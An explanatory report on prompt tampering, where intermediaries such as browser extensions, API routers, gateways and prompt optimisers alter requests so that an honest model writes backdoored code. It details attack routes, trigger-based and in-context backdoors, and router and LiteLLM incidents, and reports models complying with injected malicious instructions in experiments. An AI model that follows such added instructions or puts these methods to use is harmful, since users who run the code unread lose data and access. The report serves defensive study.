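# Prompt tampering by intermediaries and backdoors in AI-generated code that is run unread

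## What is prompt tampering, and how can it put a backdoor into generated code?

Prompt tampering means changing a user's request to an AI model, without the user's knowledge, before it reaches the model. If the request is for computer code, the change can lead the model to write a program that does what the user wanted but also does something hidden that the user never asked for. This hidden addition is called a code backdoor. It can appear even if the model works properly and the company running it is honest, because the model is responding to the altered request.

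A user's request seldom goes straight to the model. *Injecting Falsehoods* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2025) lists browser extensions, plugin systems and the software layers of an application among the components that handle a question on its way. An intermediary is any software, service or person that handles a request in this way. The provider is the company that runs the model and returns its answers. The prompt is everything the model receives as input for one answer, including the user's request, standing instructions, earlier messages and attached files. Most users never see all of this text in one place.

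### A script that renames photos

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant for a short script that renames each photo in a folder by the date it was taken. An intermediary relaying the request adds an instruction for the script to also carry out an action of the attacker's choosing. The model receives a single block of text, with nothing that reliably marks where the user's words end and the added ones begin, so it writes a script that does both. The intermediary passes the answer back unchanged. The user runs the script and finds every photo correctly named, but the script has also carried out the attacker's action, with whatever access to files and the network the user's account has.

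The chat window still shows the original request. Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beware EviLLM*, a study of third parties who tamper with AI code generation, that an attacker working inside the browser has to ensure this, since the altered text would otherwise appear in the conversation. The provider also has little evidence of the tampering. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), an analysis of weak points between the stages of AI systems, describes the provider's filters as receiving a formally valid request that may no longer reflect what the user meant. The paper argues this from the architecture and did not compromise a real client, but it is hard to see how it could be wrong, since the provider receives only the altered request.

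In *MaPPing Your Model*, Heibel and Lowd (2024) added short instructions to programming prompts, and most of the models they tested followed them nearly every time while still writing working code. They attribute this to the instructions being reasonable in other contexts. For example, fixing the starting value of a random-number generator is normal when debugging, but it is a serious weakness in a program that generates secret keys. The attack didn't need a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get a model past its safety training.

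### Code that a user copies and code that an agent runs

With a chat assistant, the user handles the photo script before it runs. Ryu and colleagues describe how the user types into a web page, the browser sends the text to the provider's service, the service adds stored preferences and earlier messages, and the model's code comes back to the browser. The user may ask for changes, then copies the code into an editor and looks it over before running it. The user therefore has at least two chances to read the code, once in the browser and once in the editor, and the code does nothing until the user runs it.

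A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on the user's machine over many steps, and it needs none of this handling. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which it works. The agent sends the model a prompt and a list of the tools it can use. The model replies with tool calls, which are structured instructions such as a shell command, and the agent carries them out and sends back the results. On a developer's machine, those commands run with the developer's own permissions. An agent asked to rename photos might write the script and run it before the user has opened the file. Every turn of the loop sends another prompt, which gives an intermediary another chance to tamper.

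What the user reads can therefore differ from what the machine does. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the model's response as a pair, r = (x, c), where x is the prose that the developer reads and c is the structured part that the agent executes. Someone could read every word of x and still not know what c contains. As *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) notes, c may hold file edits, shell commands or changes to the outside packages a project uses, so a change to c alters the project itself. Some agents ask the user's permission before an action, but under auto-approval they act without asking each time.

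### An altered request or an altered answer

Given a user's request q, a model M produces code M(q). (M(q) is a sample, because a model's output varies from one run to the next.) In prompt tampering, an intermediary replaces q with q', and the user receives M(q') believing it is M(q). In response tampering, the intermediary leaves q alone but changes M(q) before it reaches the user or the agent. Xie and colleagues define a faithful relay in a way that excludes both. The request that arrives must match the one the client sent, and the response that the client accepts must match the one the provider returned.

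It helps to be exact about when tampering has succeeded. Fastowski and colleagues, who worked with factual questions and not with code, count a success when the altered question yields a wrong answer to the original one. They consider only questions that the model gets right when nobody interferes. Code needs a different test, because a script that failed to rename the photos would send its user looking for the fault. Let F(q, y) = 1 when program y does what q asks, and let B(y) = 1 when y contains the behaviour the attacker wants. Tampering has then worked when

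F(q, M(q')) = 1 and B(M(q')) = 1, although B(M(q)) = 0.

Heibel and Lowd's main experiment applies the first two parts, requiring the program to pass its ordinary tests and contain the planted flaw. The last part matters too, because Ryu and colleagues found that GPT-4o, the OpenAI model they tested in January 2025, wrote code with certain kinds of security weakness in response to innocent prompts. An attacker would not have needed to tamper with the prompts in those cases, and counting flawed programs would wrongly attribute the flaws to tampering.

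A model does not always follow an altered request. When Ryu and colleagues inserted an instruction to build database queries in a plainly unsafe way, GPT-4o still used the safe method. With some other weaknesses, it complied but added a warning in its explanation, where the user could read it. An attacker who changes the finished answer avoids this problem, because safety training affects what a model generates but cannot prevent later changes to the text. Accordingly, rewriting the answer was more effective than altering the request in Luo and colleagues' experiments on coding tasks.

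Fastowski and colleagues give two reasons for an attacker to alter the request instead of the answer. First, many of the components they consider handle the outgoing question but not the returning answer, so the request is all they can change. Second, a falsehood that the model writes itself sounds like the model, whereas a clumsy edit to its answer might not. The second reason seems weaker now, because Luo and colleagues' attacker passes the altered answer back through the same model, which rewrites the surrounding prose in its usual style. A more durable advantage is that M(q') is a genuine answer from the provider. If providers signed their answers cryptographically, checking the signature would expose an altered M(q), but M(q') would carry a valid signature. Only a check that also covered the request would reveal the tampering.

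### Four points of attack

The request and the answer are not the only places where an attacker can intervene. Writing d for outside material that the model reads along with the request, and M' for a model with altered weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves), the possibilities are these:

| What the attacker changes | What the user receives | What the attacker needs |
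|---|---|---|
| The request | M(q') | A place on the way to the model, or access to settings that add text to the request |
| The answer | An altered M(q) | A place on the way back |
| The material the model reads | M(q, d') | Control of a page or file that the model will read |
| The model's weights | M'(q) | Influence over training, or over the copy that people download |

Ryu and colleagues built one attack on the request and one on the answer. The first used a stolen account to fill in ChatGPT's Custom Instructions, a setting whose text the service adds to each prompt. The second used a browser extension that shows the original code on the page but puts different code on the clipboard when the user presses the copy button. A second model, run by the attacker, generates the substitute. A user who reviewed the code only in the browser would not see the code they had copied.

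Attacks on the answer are also the most clearly documented outside the laboratory. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) studied API routers, which are services that forward requests for many models from one address, and found that 9 of 428 were injecting malicious code.

An attack through the material the model reads is called an indirect prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in a web page, a document or a file in a code repository and waits for a model to read them. In the photo example, this could be a web page about camera date formats that an agent reads before writing the script. The attacker doesn't change q. *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (2025) describes the same attack through uploaded files, where an embedded instruction becomes part of the model's input and the model may treat it as if it came from the user. The attacker has to write the instruction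 in advance, without knowing who will read it or what for, whereas an intermediary sees the request first and can fit the addition to it.

The opposite term, direct prompt injection, has two meanings. *Takedown* (2025), a study of attacks on coding agents, uses it for an attack on the user, in which an adversary adds instructions to the user's input or to the system prompt (the standing instructions of an application). This meaning includes prompt tampering. Heibel and Lowd use the term for an attack by the user, who tries to override the system prompt.

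Changing the weights takes more preparation than altering requests, because the attacker needs influence over the training data or over the model that people install. *A Disguised Wolf Is More Harmful Than a Toothless Tiger* (2024) describes a scheme in which a compromised model adds malicious code without breaking the surrounding program and adjusts to its victim: direct attacks for people who will run anything, subtle weaknesses for those who can program, and clean code for experts who might catch it. *Patcher* (2026) gives a case in which a particular phrase in a function's documentation makes a model write code that deletes files, followed by the correct code for the task, so that the program still compiles. Such behaviour is hard to change once it is in the weights, whereas an intermediary who alters requests can ask for something different at any time. Xie and colleagues assume that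 the model and the provider are honest. Prompt tampering is defined by the same assumption, that M is sound but the prompt it receives has been altered.

### Two meanings of "backdoor"

Research on language models often uses "backdoor" to mean hidden behaviour in the model itself rather than in a program. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) specifies a backdoor by a clean task that the model performs on normal inputs, a trigger condition, and a target behaviour that appears when the trigger is present. In one of its examples, the model checks code for security flaws rather than writing a program, and it answers "safe" whenever the code contains a certain odd piece of syntax.

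A model backdoor is hidden behaviour that training has put into a model's weights. A code backdoor is hidden behaviour in a program that serves an attacker while the program still does what the user wanted. Either can exist without the other, though they sometimes occur together. *AKRASIA* (Chua, Nambiar and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who intercepts a prompt, or who runs a service that improves people's prompts, and who adds both a trigger and the matching instructions to the text. The paper calls this a backdoor attack on the model, although it doesn't change the weights. In one version, the generated program also has a code backdoor, because it installs a package that gives the attacker remote access.

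Some code backdoors act as soon as the program runs, like the further action in the photo script. Others are planted weaknesses, such as an encryption key that is too short, and do nothing until somebody exploits them. Much of the experimental evidence, including that of Ryu and colleagues and of Heibel and Lowd, concerns planted weaknesses. These matter a good deal in a public website but hardly at all in a script that runs once on a laptop, so results about one kind of backdoor do not necessarily apply to the other.

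### Trusting tools, and three conditions for harm

Worry about tools built by someone else is much older than language models. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, describes tampering with a compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. His compiler recognised the Unix login program and made it accept an extra password that he knew. It also recognised its own source code and put both changes back whenever someone recompiled it, so he could delete every trace from the source. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), a post on the programming blog research!rsc, dates the lecture itself to October 1983 and the code to about 1975. It also describes running the original code, which consists of 99 lines and a short script.

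Thompson's moral was that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Inspecting the source would not have revealed the backdoor, because it was not in the source. Prompt tampering is milder in this respect. The tool is sound but someone has changed its input, and the backdoor usually arrives in source code that the user could read. Whether it is caught then depends largely on whether anyone reads that code.

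For prompt tampering to cause harm, three conditions have to hold together:

1. Someone is able to alter the request.
2. The model complies with the altered request.
3. The code runs without anyone noticing the addition.

As a probability, this is a product in which each factor depends on the ones before it:

P(harm) = P(altered) × P(complies | altered) × P(runs unnoticed | altered, complies).

A model that complies every time is no danger to a user whose requests arrive intact, so a high compliance rate in an experiment is little evidence by itself of how often people are harmed. Heibel and Lowd measured compliance and assumed the other two conditions. Ryu and colleagues also tested whether 21 participants noticed, but started with an account or browser that the attacker already controlled.

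The factors also affect one another, because the attacker chooses what to ask for. A blatant addition is easier for a reader to spot, and a model may refuse it or mention it in the answer. A slightly weak encryption setting is more likely to get past both the reader and the model, since few programmers know offhand which key lengths are still considered safe. But it helps the attacker only if the program ends up protecting something the attacker can reach.

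## Who can alter a request on its way to the model?

A coding request can pass through half a dozen programs and services before it reaches the provider. Some run on the user's own machine, one may belong to an employer, and others may belong to companies or individuals the user knows nothing about. Nearly all of them need the request as readable text to do their work, and software that can read a request and pass it on can usually change it too. The table lists them in the order the request reaches them.

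| Place on the path | What someone there can read and change | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Text typed into a chat page, and the answers shown there | An extension that the user installs, or control of its updates |
| Editor add-on | The prompts it sends, the open project, and often the user's other files | The same, or a way into the marketplace that distributes it |
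| Prompt-rewriting service | Every prompt that people submit to it | Ownership of the service, or influence over the feedback it learns from |
| Address setting | Nothing by itself, but it decides who handles every later request | The ability to change one line of configuration |
| API router or reseller | Every request and answer, with any files and passwords in them | Ownership of a router, a break-in, or a place further along a chain of routers |
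| Company gateway | The same, for everyone in the company | Administrator access, a flaw in the software, or a malicious release of it |
| Network | Only encrypted traffic, in the normal case | A certificate that the user's device wrongly trusts |

Someone in any of these positions could alter the request, which is the first condition for harm. The positions differ a good deal in how hard they are to reach and in how much evidence there is that anyone has misused them.

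### Browser extensions and editor add-ons

A request can first be altered in the chat box where the user types it. The box is part of a web page, and many browser extensions work by reading and modifying web pages. LayerX's *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks* describes an extension that reads what a user has typed, adds instructions to it and hides the evidence. According to LayerX, any extension could do this, even one without special permissions. The company built demonstrations for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and SecurityWeek's *Browser Extensions Pose Serious Threat to Gen-AI Tools Handling Sensitive Data* reports that the company also tried the method on Copilot, Claude and DeepSeek.

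LayerX sells browser security, so it benefits if the threat looks large. But the mechanism is ordinary, and Ryu and colleagues used the same kind of access to swap the code on a user's clipboard. LayerX's demonstrations showed data being stolen from conversations. The same technique can add a line to a programming request, though the model may not obey it. A browser extension also cannot alter a request that a coding agent sends from a terminal.

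An editor add-on has more access, because it runs as a program on the developer's machine and can usually open any file the developer can. If it connects to an AI model, it also assembles the prompt. Attackers gained this position in October 2026 through the add-on marketplace of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Cursor's *Security notice* of 29 October reports that the marketplace offered a maliciously modified copy of the Claude Code extension, which connects the editor to Anthropic's coding agent, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time that day. By Cursor's count, it affected at most 5,000 users. The notice names version 2.1.313 of the extension, and the Japanese version, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, also lists 2.1.312.

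The extension collected details of the machine, including the username, the working directories and the names (but not the values) of environment variables, and sent them to the attackers' server. It also tried to set up lasting remote access through SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to another computer. It added the attackers' key to the list of keys allowed to log in, and tried to switch on the machine's SSH service and open a tunnel to the attackers' server. On most machines the extension lacked the administrator rights needed to switch on the service, so the attackers could not have logged in. The key and the background scripts still stayed behind, and Cursor warned that uninstalling the extension might not remove them.

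The attackers got in through old AI sessions. CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026), citing the news site BleepingComputer, reports that they first obtained an access key held by Fireworks AI, a company Cursor used to train and run models. The key opened a store of past coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025. Some of those sessions contained credentials that nobody had removed, and the attackers reportedly used them to get into more of Cursor's systems. They then used a stolen marketplace credential to publish the extension.

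An extension in that position could have rewritten every prompt a developer sent to Claude, but nothing in Cursor's list of what this one did suggests that it rewrote any. The attackers attacked developers' computers directly. Someone who can already run code on a developer's computer has little reason to tamper with prompts to get a model to write malicious code.

### Services that rewrite prompts

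Some users pass a request through a tool that rewrites it more clearly before it goes to the model. The tool receives the whole prompt and can return any text, and users expect it to change their words. In the attack that Chua and colleagues built, the attacker runs such a tool.

An attacker may be able to influence a system prompt without controlling the tool that writes it. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies prompt optimisers, which companies use to improve an application's system prompt. In each round, an optimiser answers a batch of queries under the current prompt, a scoring model rates the answers, and a language model uses the ratings to improve the prompt for the next round. The attacker in the study cannot modify the model's weights or the optimiser, but can insert queries into the batch or tamper with the ratings.

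Zhao and colleagues ran 50 rounds of ten queries each, with GPT-4.1 both answering and rewriting. They then measured how many harmful requests, from a separate set of 300, the model would fulfil under the optimised prompt. If ASR_0 is the share at the start and ASR_1 to ASR_N are the shares after each round, their measure is

ΔASR = max(ASR_1, …, ASR_N) − ASR_0.

Harmful queries alone did not increase the share of harmful requests fulfilled when the ratings rewarded helpfulness (ΔASR = −0.02). The optimiser responded to them by writing a more cautious prompt. Controlling the ratings had a much larger effect. When the researchers gave the optimiser harmfulness scores while still telling it to maximise helpfulness, the share rose from 0.07 to 0.54. An attacker without access to the real ratings could still append fake ones to the queries, which raised the share by 0.23, or by 0.10 when only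 a tenth of the data contained them. Marking the suspect text to distinguish it from genuine feedback reduced the increase from 0.23 to 0.07.

These figures probably overstate the danger somewhat, since ΔASR takes the worst of 50 rounds and a company might stop at a better one. They also measure how readily a model helps people who ask for harmful things, rather than whether it puts backdoors in code. Zhao and colleagues did not try to steer an optimiser into requesting weak encryption or an extra download for users who asked for neither. If someone managed it, one poisoned optimisation would alter every user's request, because an application sends its system prompt with each one.

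### Settings that send requests elsewhere

A coding agent stores the address of its model service in a setting usually called the base URL. Developers routinely change it to connect the agent to a router or a company's gateway. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a commentary on Liu and colleagues' router study, observes that because this one change is enough to add a router, the router "gets added without a decision".

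The setting only determines where requests go, but whoever controls the new address receives every later request, including the files and earlier messages that the agent attaches. The agent keeps working normally as long as the server there passes everything along. To change the setting, an attacker needs to get the new address into a configuration file or an environment variable. A malicious installation script could do that, and so could a project folder if the agent accepts settings from the folder it is working in. The easiest method, which requires no break-in, is to publish a guide that offers free or discounted access to a popular model and tells readers which address to paste in.

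### API routers and resellers

An API router, as Xie and colleagues describe it, checks the customer's credential, picks a provider account from a pool it manages, attaches that account's key, forwards the request, relays the answer and records the usage for billing. Routers are useful to developers because one key works for many models, a second provider can take over when the first fails, and prices may be lower. A reseller may also be the practical way to reach a provider where direct access is restricted or expensive.

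Routers are widely used. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* reports more than 240 million downloads of the packaged version of LiteLLM, an open-source router that people run themselves, and about 40,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenRouter, a hosted service, offers over 400 models from more than 60 providers. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so LiteLLM has far fewer than 240 million users, but the figure does suggest that a good deal of traffic goes through routers.

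People often assume that encryption protects them here, since every connection involved uses it. Encryption in transit protects text between the two ends of a connection. When an agent talks to a provider directly, the ends are the developer's machine and the provider, and nobody in between can read the request or change it undetected. When the developer enters a router's address, the router becomes the far end. The following then happens:

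1. The agent checks the router's certificate, which is valid, because this really is the router the developer chose.
2. The agent encrypts the request so that only the router can read it.
3. The router decrypts the request and holds it as plain text.
4. The router opens a second encrypted connection, to the provider, and sends whatever text it now wants to send.

A router can alter a request without breaking any encryption. A path with k routers has k + 1 encrypted connections, and the request is unencrypted at each router. Stricter certificate checks don't prevent this, because they only confirm that the agent has reached the router the developer picked.

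A request can pass through more intermediaries than the developer knows about. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* repeats an example from Liu and colleagues' paper in which a developer buys access from a seller on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The seller gets its keys from a larger aggregator, which sends traffic through OpenRouter, which passes it to the company that hosts the model. All four can read and change the request, but the developer chose only the seller. An honest router later in the chain cannot tell whether an earlier one altered the request.

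### What Liu and colleagues found in 428 routers

Liu and colleagues looked for dishonest routers in April 2026. They bought access to 28 paid routers from Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and Shopify shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, which describes the study from its full text, they registered an account with each router and connected a coding agent that ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do no damage. They gave the agent both their own tasks and tasks from TerminalBench 2.0, a public benchmark of command-line work. These tasks involve shell commands, package installations and file changes, which a dishonest router could tamper with.

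The researchers executed every returned tool call and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A second AI agent reviewed the suspicious runs and sorted them into benign rewriting, potentially malicious and confirmed malicious. They counted a router as injecting malicious code only if a returned tool call contained a command or a package under an attacker's control. They also sent planted secrets through the routers, including keys to Amazon's cloud service that would reveal any later use, and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small sum.

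Nine of the 428 routers, about 2%, injected malicious code. One was paid and eight were free. Two of the free ones did so only under certain conditions. The first injected nothing for the first 50 requests, so a short trial would have missed it. The second injected code only when the agent ran commands under auto-approval and the project was written in Rust or Go. Seventeen free routers led to later use of a planted Amazon key, and one emptied the wallet, which cost the researchers less than $50. Some press reports give 26 injecting routers, which may come from adding the seventeen key thefts to the nine injections.

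Each count is a minimum for the routers tested, because the tests would have missed a router whose trigger they never set off, or one that copied the planted keys and saved them for later. The data also cannot show whether paying for access makes tampering less likely, since one case in 28 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere between about 0.1% and 18%.

The 2% figure also does not represent routers in general. Most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free routers used one of two open-source templates, sub2api and new-api. The study left out company deployments and invitation-only services, and did not test OpenRouter or LiteLLM. Because it counted routers rather than customers, the share of requests at risk could be far below 2% if the nine routers had few users, or higher if one of them was popular.

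#### The decoy experiments

An honest router can become dangerous if it sends its traffic through someone else's account or server. Liu and colleagues ran two experiments to see how easily that happens. In the first, they leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators frequent. Other people used the key to process 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The traffic included more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers could not always tell whether the person who had picked up the key was a router operator, an unrelated stranger, or someone further along a chain.

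For the second experiment, the researchers set up decoy relay servers with deliberately weak security on 20 web domains and 20 separate internet addresses. Outsiders made more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. The decoys eventually became part of working routes that carried other people's coding sessions. About 2 billion tokens passed through them in all. The traffic included 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines, and those sessions exposed 99 different credentials.

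The researchers could have changed any command in any of those 440 sessions, or added to any request. In 401 of them (91%), the agent was running under auto-approval, so a changed command would have run without the user being asked. Developers whose requests end up on a badly secured relay are probably not typical, so the 91% may not hold for developers in general. I find it more telling that the researchers received this traffic just by leaving servers open, without attacking any router or directly deceiving any developer.

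### Company gateways and the LiteLLM releases

Many companies run their own router, usually called a gateway, through which all employees' requests pass. They use it to control spending, keep records and stop confidential data from leaving. A gateway can read and alter requests just as a reseller's router can, and it may add standing instructions to every request as a matter of company policy, but the employer is answerable for it. To tamper with requests there, an outsider therefore needs an administrator's access, a flaw in the gateway's software, or a way to corrupt the software before the company installs it.

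*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* lists eleven LiteLLM vulnerabilities that were added to a public database for Python software on 1 October 2026. One let any logged-in user make the gateway send its provider keys to a server the user chose. LiteLLM's developers have also fixed a flaw that, under certain conditions, let outsiders access protected management functions without logging in. A thief can use stolen keys to run up bills, but someone who can manage the gateway is much closer to controlling what it forwards.

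Attackers have corrupted LiteLLM itself twice. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on 24 March 2026 to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. The malicious code searched the machine for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them, and sent them to a web domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. Companies that ran the official packaged version of the gateway were not affected, because it pinned its components to specific versions. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reported in August that malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

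Accounts differ on how the attackers got in. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* attributes the March incident to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package in place of the intended one, and the router study gives the same explanation. LiteLLM's developers believe that the attackers came through Trivy, a security scanner in their release process, and used stolen credentials to upload the packages. The developers' account is the better one to follow because they had the logs, although they were still investigating when they wrote it. Help Net Security also points out that the malicious code had access to every request and response on an affected system, but LiteLLM's notice describes a program for stealing credentials and mentions no altered requests.

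LiteLLM was compromised a second time on 21 October 2026, when its own release system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. According to LiteLLM, this version stole credentials and loaded tools for running further code remotely. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that had been in a public code repository since May and led to the theft of three GitHub access tokens. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen tokens to submit and approve the malicious change.

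The October compromise was worse than the March one in two respects. The corrupted releases now included the packaged version of the gateway, which had been safe in March. The release system had also signed the malicious version, so checking for a valid signature would not necessarily have stopped a customer from installing it. Attackers could in principle have used the remote-code tools for anything the gateway can do, including changing prompts. LiteLLM's summary mentions only stolen credentials and the tools themselves, so in October, as in March, attackers took over a point on the request's path to the model, but there is no known prompt tampering.

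### The network itself

Someone listening on a café's wireless network is in a weaker position than any other attacker. An eavesdropper between a user's device and the far end of an encrypted connection can usually see which service the device is contacting and roughly how much it sends, and can also block the traffic. Reading or changing the request is harder because the device expects a certificate that proves it has reached the right address.

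An attacker can get around certificate checks by making the device trust a false certificate, or by finding a tool in which someone has switched the checks off. Developers sometimes do this to silence an error message. Some employers install their own certificate on company machines so that security equipment can decrypt and inspect staff traffic. That equipment can change requests just as a router can, and a developer who has never set up a router may not know it is there.

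### Has anyone altered a request to obtain backdoored code?

None of these studies, news reports or company notices describes a confirmed case of someone altering a user's request to obtain backdoored code. Liu and colleagues observed altered answers and stolen secrets. The LiteLLM releases stole credentials, and the Cursor extension tried to give attackers access to the user's machine.

The nearest thing to evidence of altered requests comes from billing records. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays (another name for routers) that sold access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They sent identical requests to the relays and the official services and compared the input token counts each reported. For one short question, the official service reported 36 tokens, while three relays reported about 4,400. Across the study, five relays reported 4,200 to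 60,000 more tokens than the official service for the same request.

Most of the five relays seem to have put a long set of instructions in front of the user's words. A surplus of 4,200 tokens is roughly three thousand words of English. The surplus was also constant, and most of it appeared as cached input, meaning text the service had processed before and could reuse. A fixed block of added instructions would produce this pattern. But a relay that simply inflated its token counts could report the same figures, and Wu and colleagues could not see what the relays sent onward. The largest surplus, about 59,500 tokens, came from a relay that seemed to wrap each request in the standing instructions of a coding tool, which may just be clumsy engineering. If the added text is real and customers don't know about it, these relays are altering requests, although nobody has shown that they do so to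 harm anyone.

In the first round of tests, Wu and colleagues also found that four relays returned tool calls when the request had forbidden them. One relay returned 24 of the 30 forbidden calls. The relays may have dropped or changed the instruction, or an upstream service may have ignored it. When the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, no relay returned forbidden calls.

They also looked for injected content, in 3,332 answers to requests for code and installation instructions, and confirmed none. This fits with Liu and colleagues' finding better than it might seem to. If 9 in 428 relays injected code, the chance that a random 20 would include no such relay is

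(1 − 9/428)^20 ≈ 0.65.

So a clean result was more likely than not, even if the earlier rate held everywhere. Wu and colleagues also sent only single harmless requests and executed nothing, so a relay that acts only on agents running under auto-approval would not have been triggered.

Routers may well rarely alter requests, since a dishonest router can change the answer instead. Altered requests are more likely where an attacker can affect only the request, as with a prompt-rewriting service, an optimiser with poisoned ratings, or the Custom Instructions in a stolen account. No one has surveyed these cases the way Liu and colleagues surveyed routers.

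Such tampering would also be hard to recognise from the client's side. A malicious command looks the same whether a router wrote it into the answer or the model produced it from an altered request, and in principle some of the nine routers could have altered requests. To tell which happened, an investigator would have to compare the request the user's machine sent with the one the provider received. The user has a record of the first and the provider may have a record of the second, but nobody ordinarily compares them.

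## How does an altered request make an honest model write a backdoor, and how often does it work?

A model treats the user's words and any added instructions as a single request. How often it carries out the added instructions depends on the model, what they ask for and how much other text surrounds them. In the most recent test in which models wrote whole programs from altered requests, the added instructions took effect 55% to 90% of the time.

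### One stream of text

A model receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) describes how software called a chat template builds that sequence. The template puts special markers at the start and end of every message and writes the sender's role, such as "user" or "tool", just after the opening marker. Typing the same characters produces ordinary tokens instead of a real marker. A model could therefore work out the role of any passage by looking back to the last real marker and reading the word after it.

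In practice, models also use a passage's style to identify its role. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes, or simple classifiers, to recognise the role label around a piece of text from a model's internal activity. In a conversation about gardening, the probes gave passages in the style of the model's private reasoning an average probability of being reasoning of 85% when the labels were correct, 83% when every label was removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's.

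An attacker who hides instructions in a web page can write them to look as if they came from the user. An intermediary doesn't need to do this, because it adds its text to the user's own message. Role labels apply to whole messages, and nothing in the model's input shows that someone else wrote the last two sentences of one. Even a model that tracked roles perfectly would attribute the addition to the user.

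*Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) models a code assistant as sampling its answer from π(· | D ∪ U), where D is the text the developer wrote and U is text from outside sources, such as imported files and pasted snippets. The union does not record which words came from D and which came from U. The paper's attacker controls only part of U. In prompt tampering, the attacker writes into D itself, so even a model that could separate D from U would follow the added text.

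### Harmful additions that look like ordinary work

An instruction that is normal in one program can be harmful in another, as with the fixed starting value for random numbers. Whether it is harmful often depends on facts outside the prompt, such as who controls a package and whether the user wanted it. Heibel and Lowd also gave mundane excuses for some of their instructions, such as an older system requiring the unsafe method. A real developer might well write the same thing, and the model has no way to check whether it is true.

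Rewording a request without changing its content can change whether a model complies. On 15 July 2026, Munir and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese open model, for code that would let a website's visitors set administrator attributes. The model refused, but it wrote the code when they put the same request in a comment in a half-finished program. This was a single illustration that they did not include in their measurements.

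In the experiment, ten small open models completed 700 unfinished web programs, each with a comment asking for something insecure. Between 77% and 92% of the completions contained a weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 2% to 5% on 700 ordinary coding tasks. The gap overstates the effect of the comments, because the tasks differed too. For example, one of the insecure tasks was to run whatever system command a visitor named, which can hardly be done safely. The prompt also told the models to complete every part that such a comment marked, so the experiment is closer to an altered request, where the model follows its instructions, than to a stray remark in a downloaded file.

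Models often don't comply when the added request is plainly malicious. Edelman and colleagues used AgentDojo, a test environment in which an agent works with simulated office tools and an attacker tries to misdirect it. Some of its malicious tasks are blatant, such as forwarding a security code to a stranger and then deleting the evidence. As a control, the researchers had the user ask for these blatant tasks directly. Claude Opus 5 carried out 29% of them, GPT-5.4 50% and Gemini 3 Pro 67%.

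This control is the closest thing in the study to prompt tampering, since an intermediary's addition also arrives as the user's own request. The tasks were office work rather than programming, and a model may have failed at some of them instead of refusing. Still, models carried out harmless requests far more often. In a second test, where the attacker's tasks were everyday ones such as forwarding an email if it came from a certain sender, forged user messages hidden in a tool's output succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%). An addition's content seems to matter much more than its source. Claude Opus 5 carried out the malicious AgentDojo tasks about equally often whether they came from the real user (28.6%) or from a forged message (29.7%).

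### A conditional rule taught by example

A prompt can also teach a model a new rule. Models pick up patterns from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, an ability that researchers call in-context learning. An attacker can include one worked example in which a certain marker appears and the solution contains something extra, and another in which the marker is missing and the solution is normal. If e stands for the examples and t for the marker, the attacker wants the model to behave like this:

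B(M(q + e + t)) = 1, but B(M(q + e)) = 0,

with B and M as before. Unlike a model backdoor, the rule disappears as soon as the prompt does.

AKRASIA, the attack that Chua and colleagues built, works this way. Its altered prompts also state the rule, so the model doesn't have to infer it from the examples alone. An intermediary may not need a conditional rule, since someone who handles every request can decide each time whether to add anything. A condition is more useful in text that stays in place for many requests, such as a system prompt or an "improved" prompt that the user saves and reuses.

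### Why ranking instructions by source does not help

AI developers have tried to deal with injected instructions by training models to rank instructions by source. In this instruction hierarchy, the company that builds an application ranks above its user, and the user ranks above web pages and other tool output. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source.

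The ranking can only separate instructions that arrive under different labels. If an intermediary adds text to the user's message, the addition has the same rank as the original request, so the ranking gives the model no reason to prefer one over the other. The two requests usually don't conflict either. For example, a helpful model asked to rename photos and install a package will do both.

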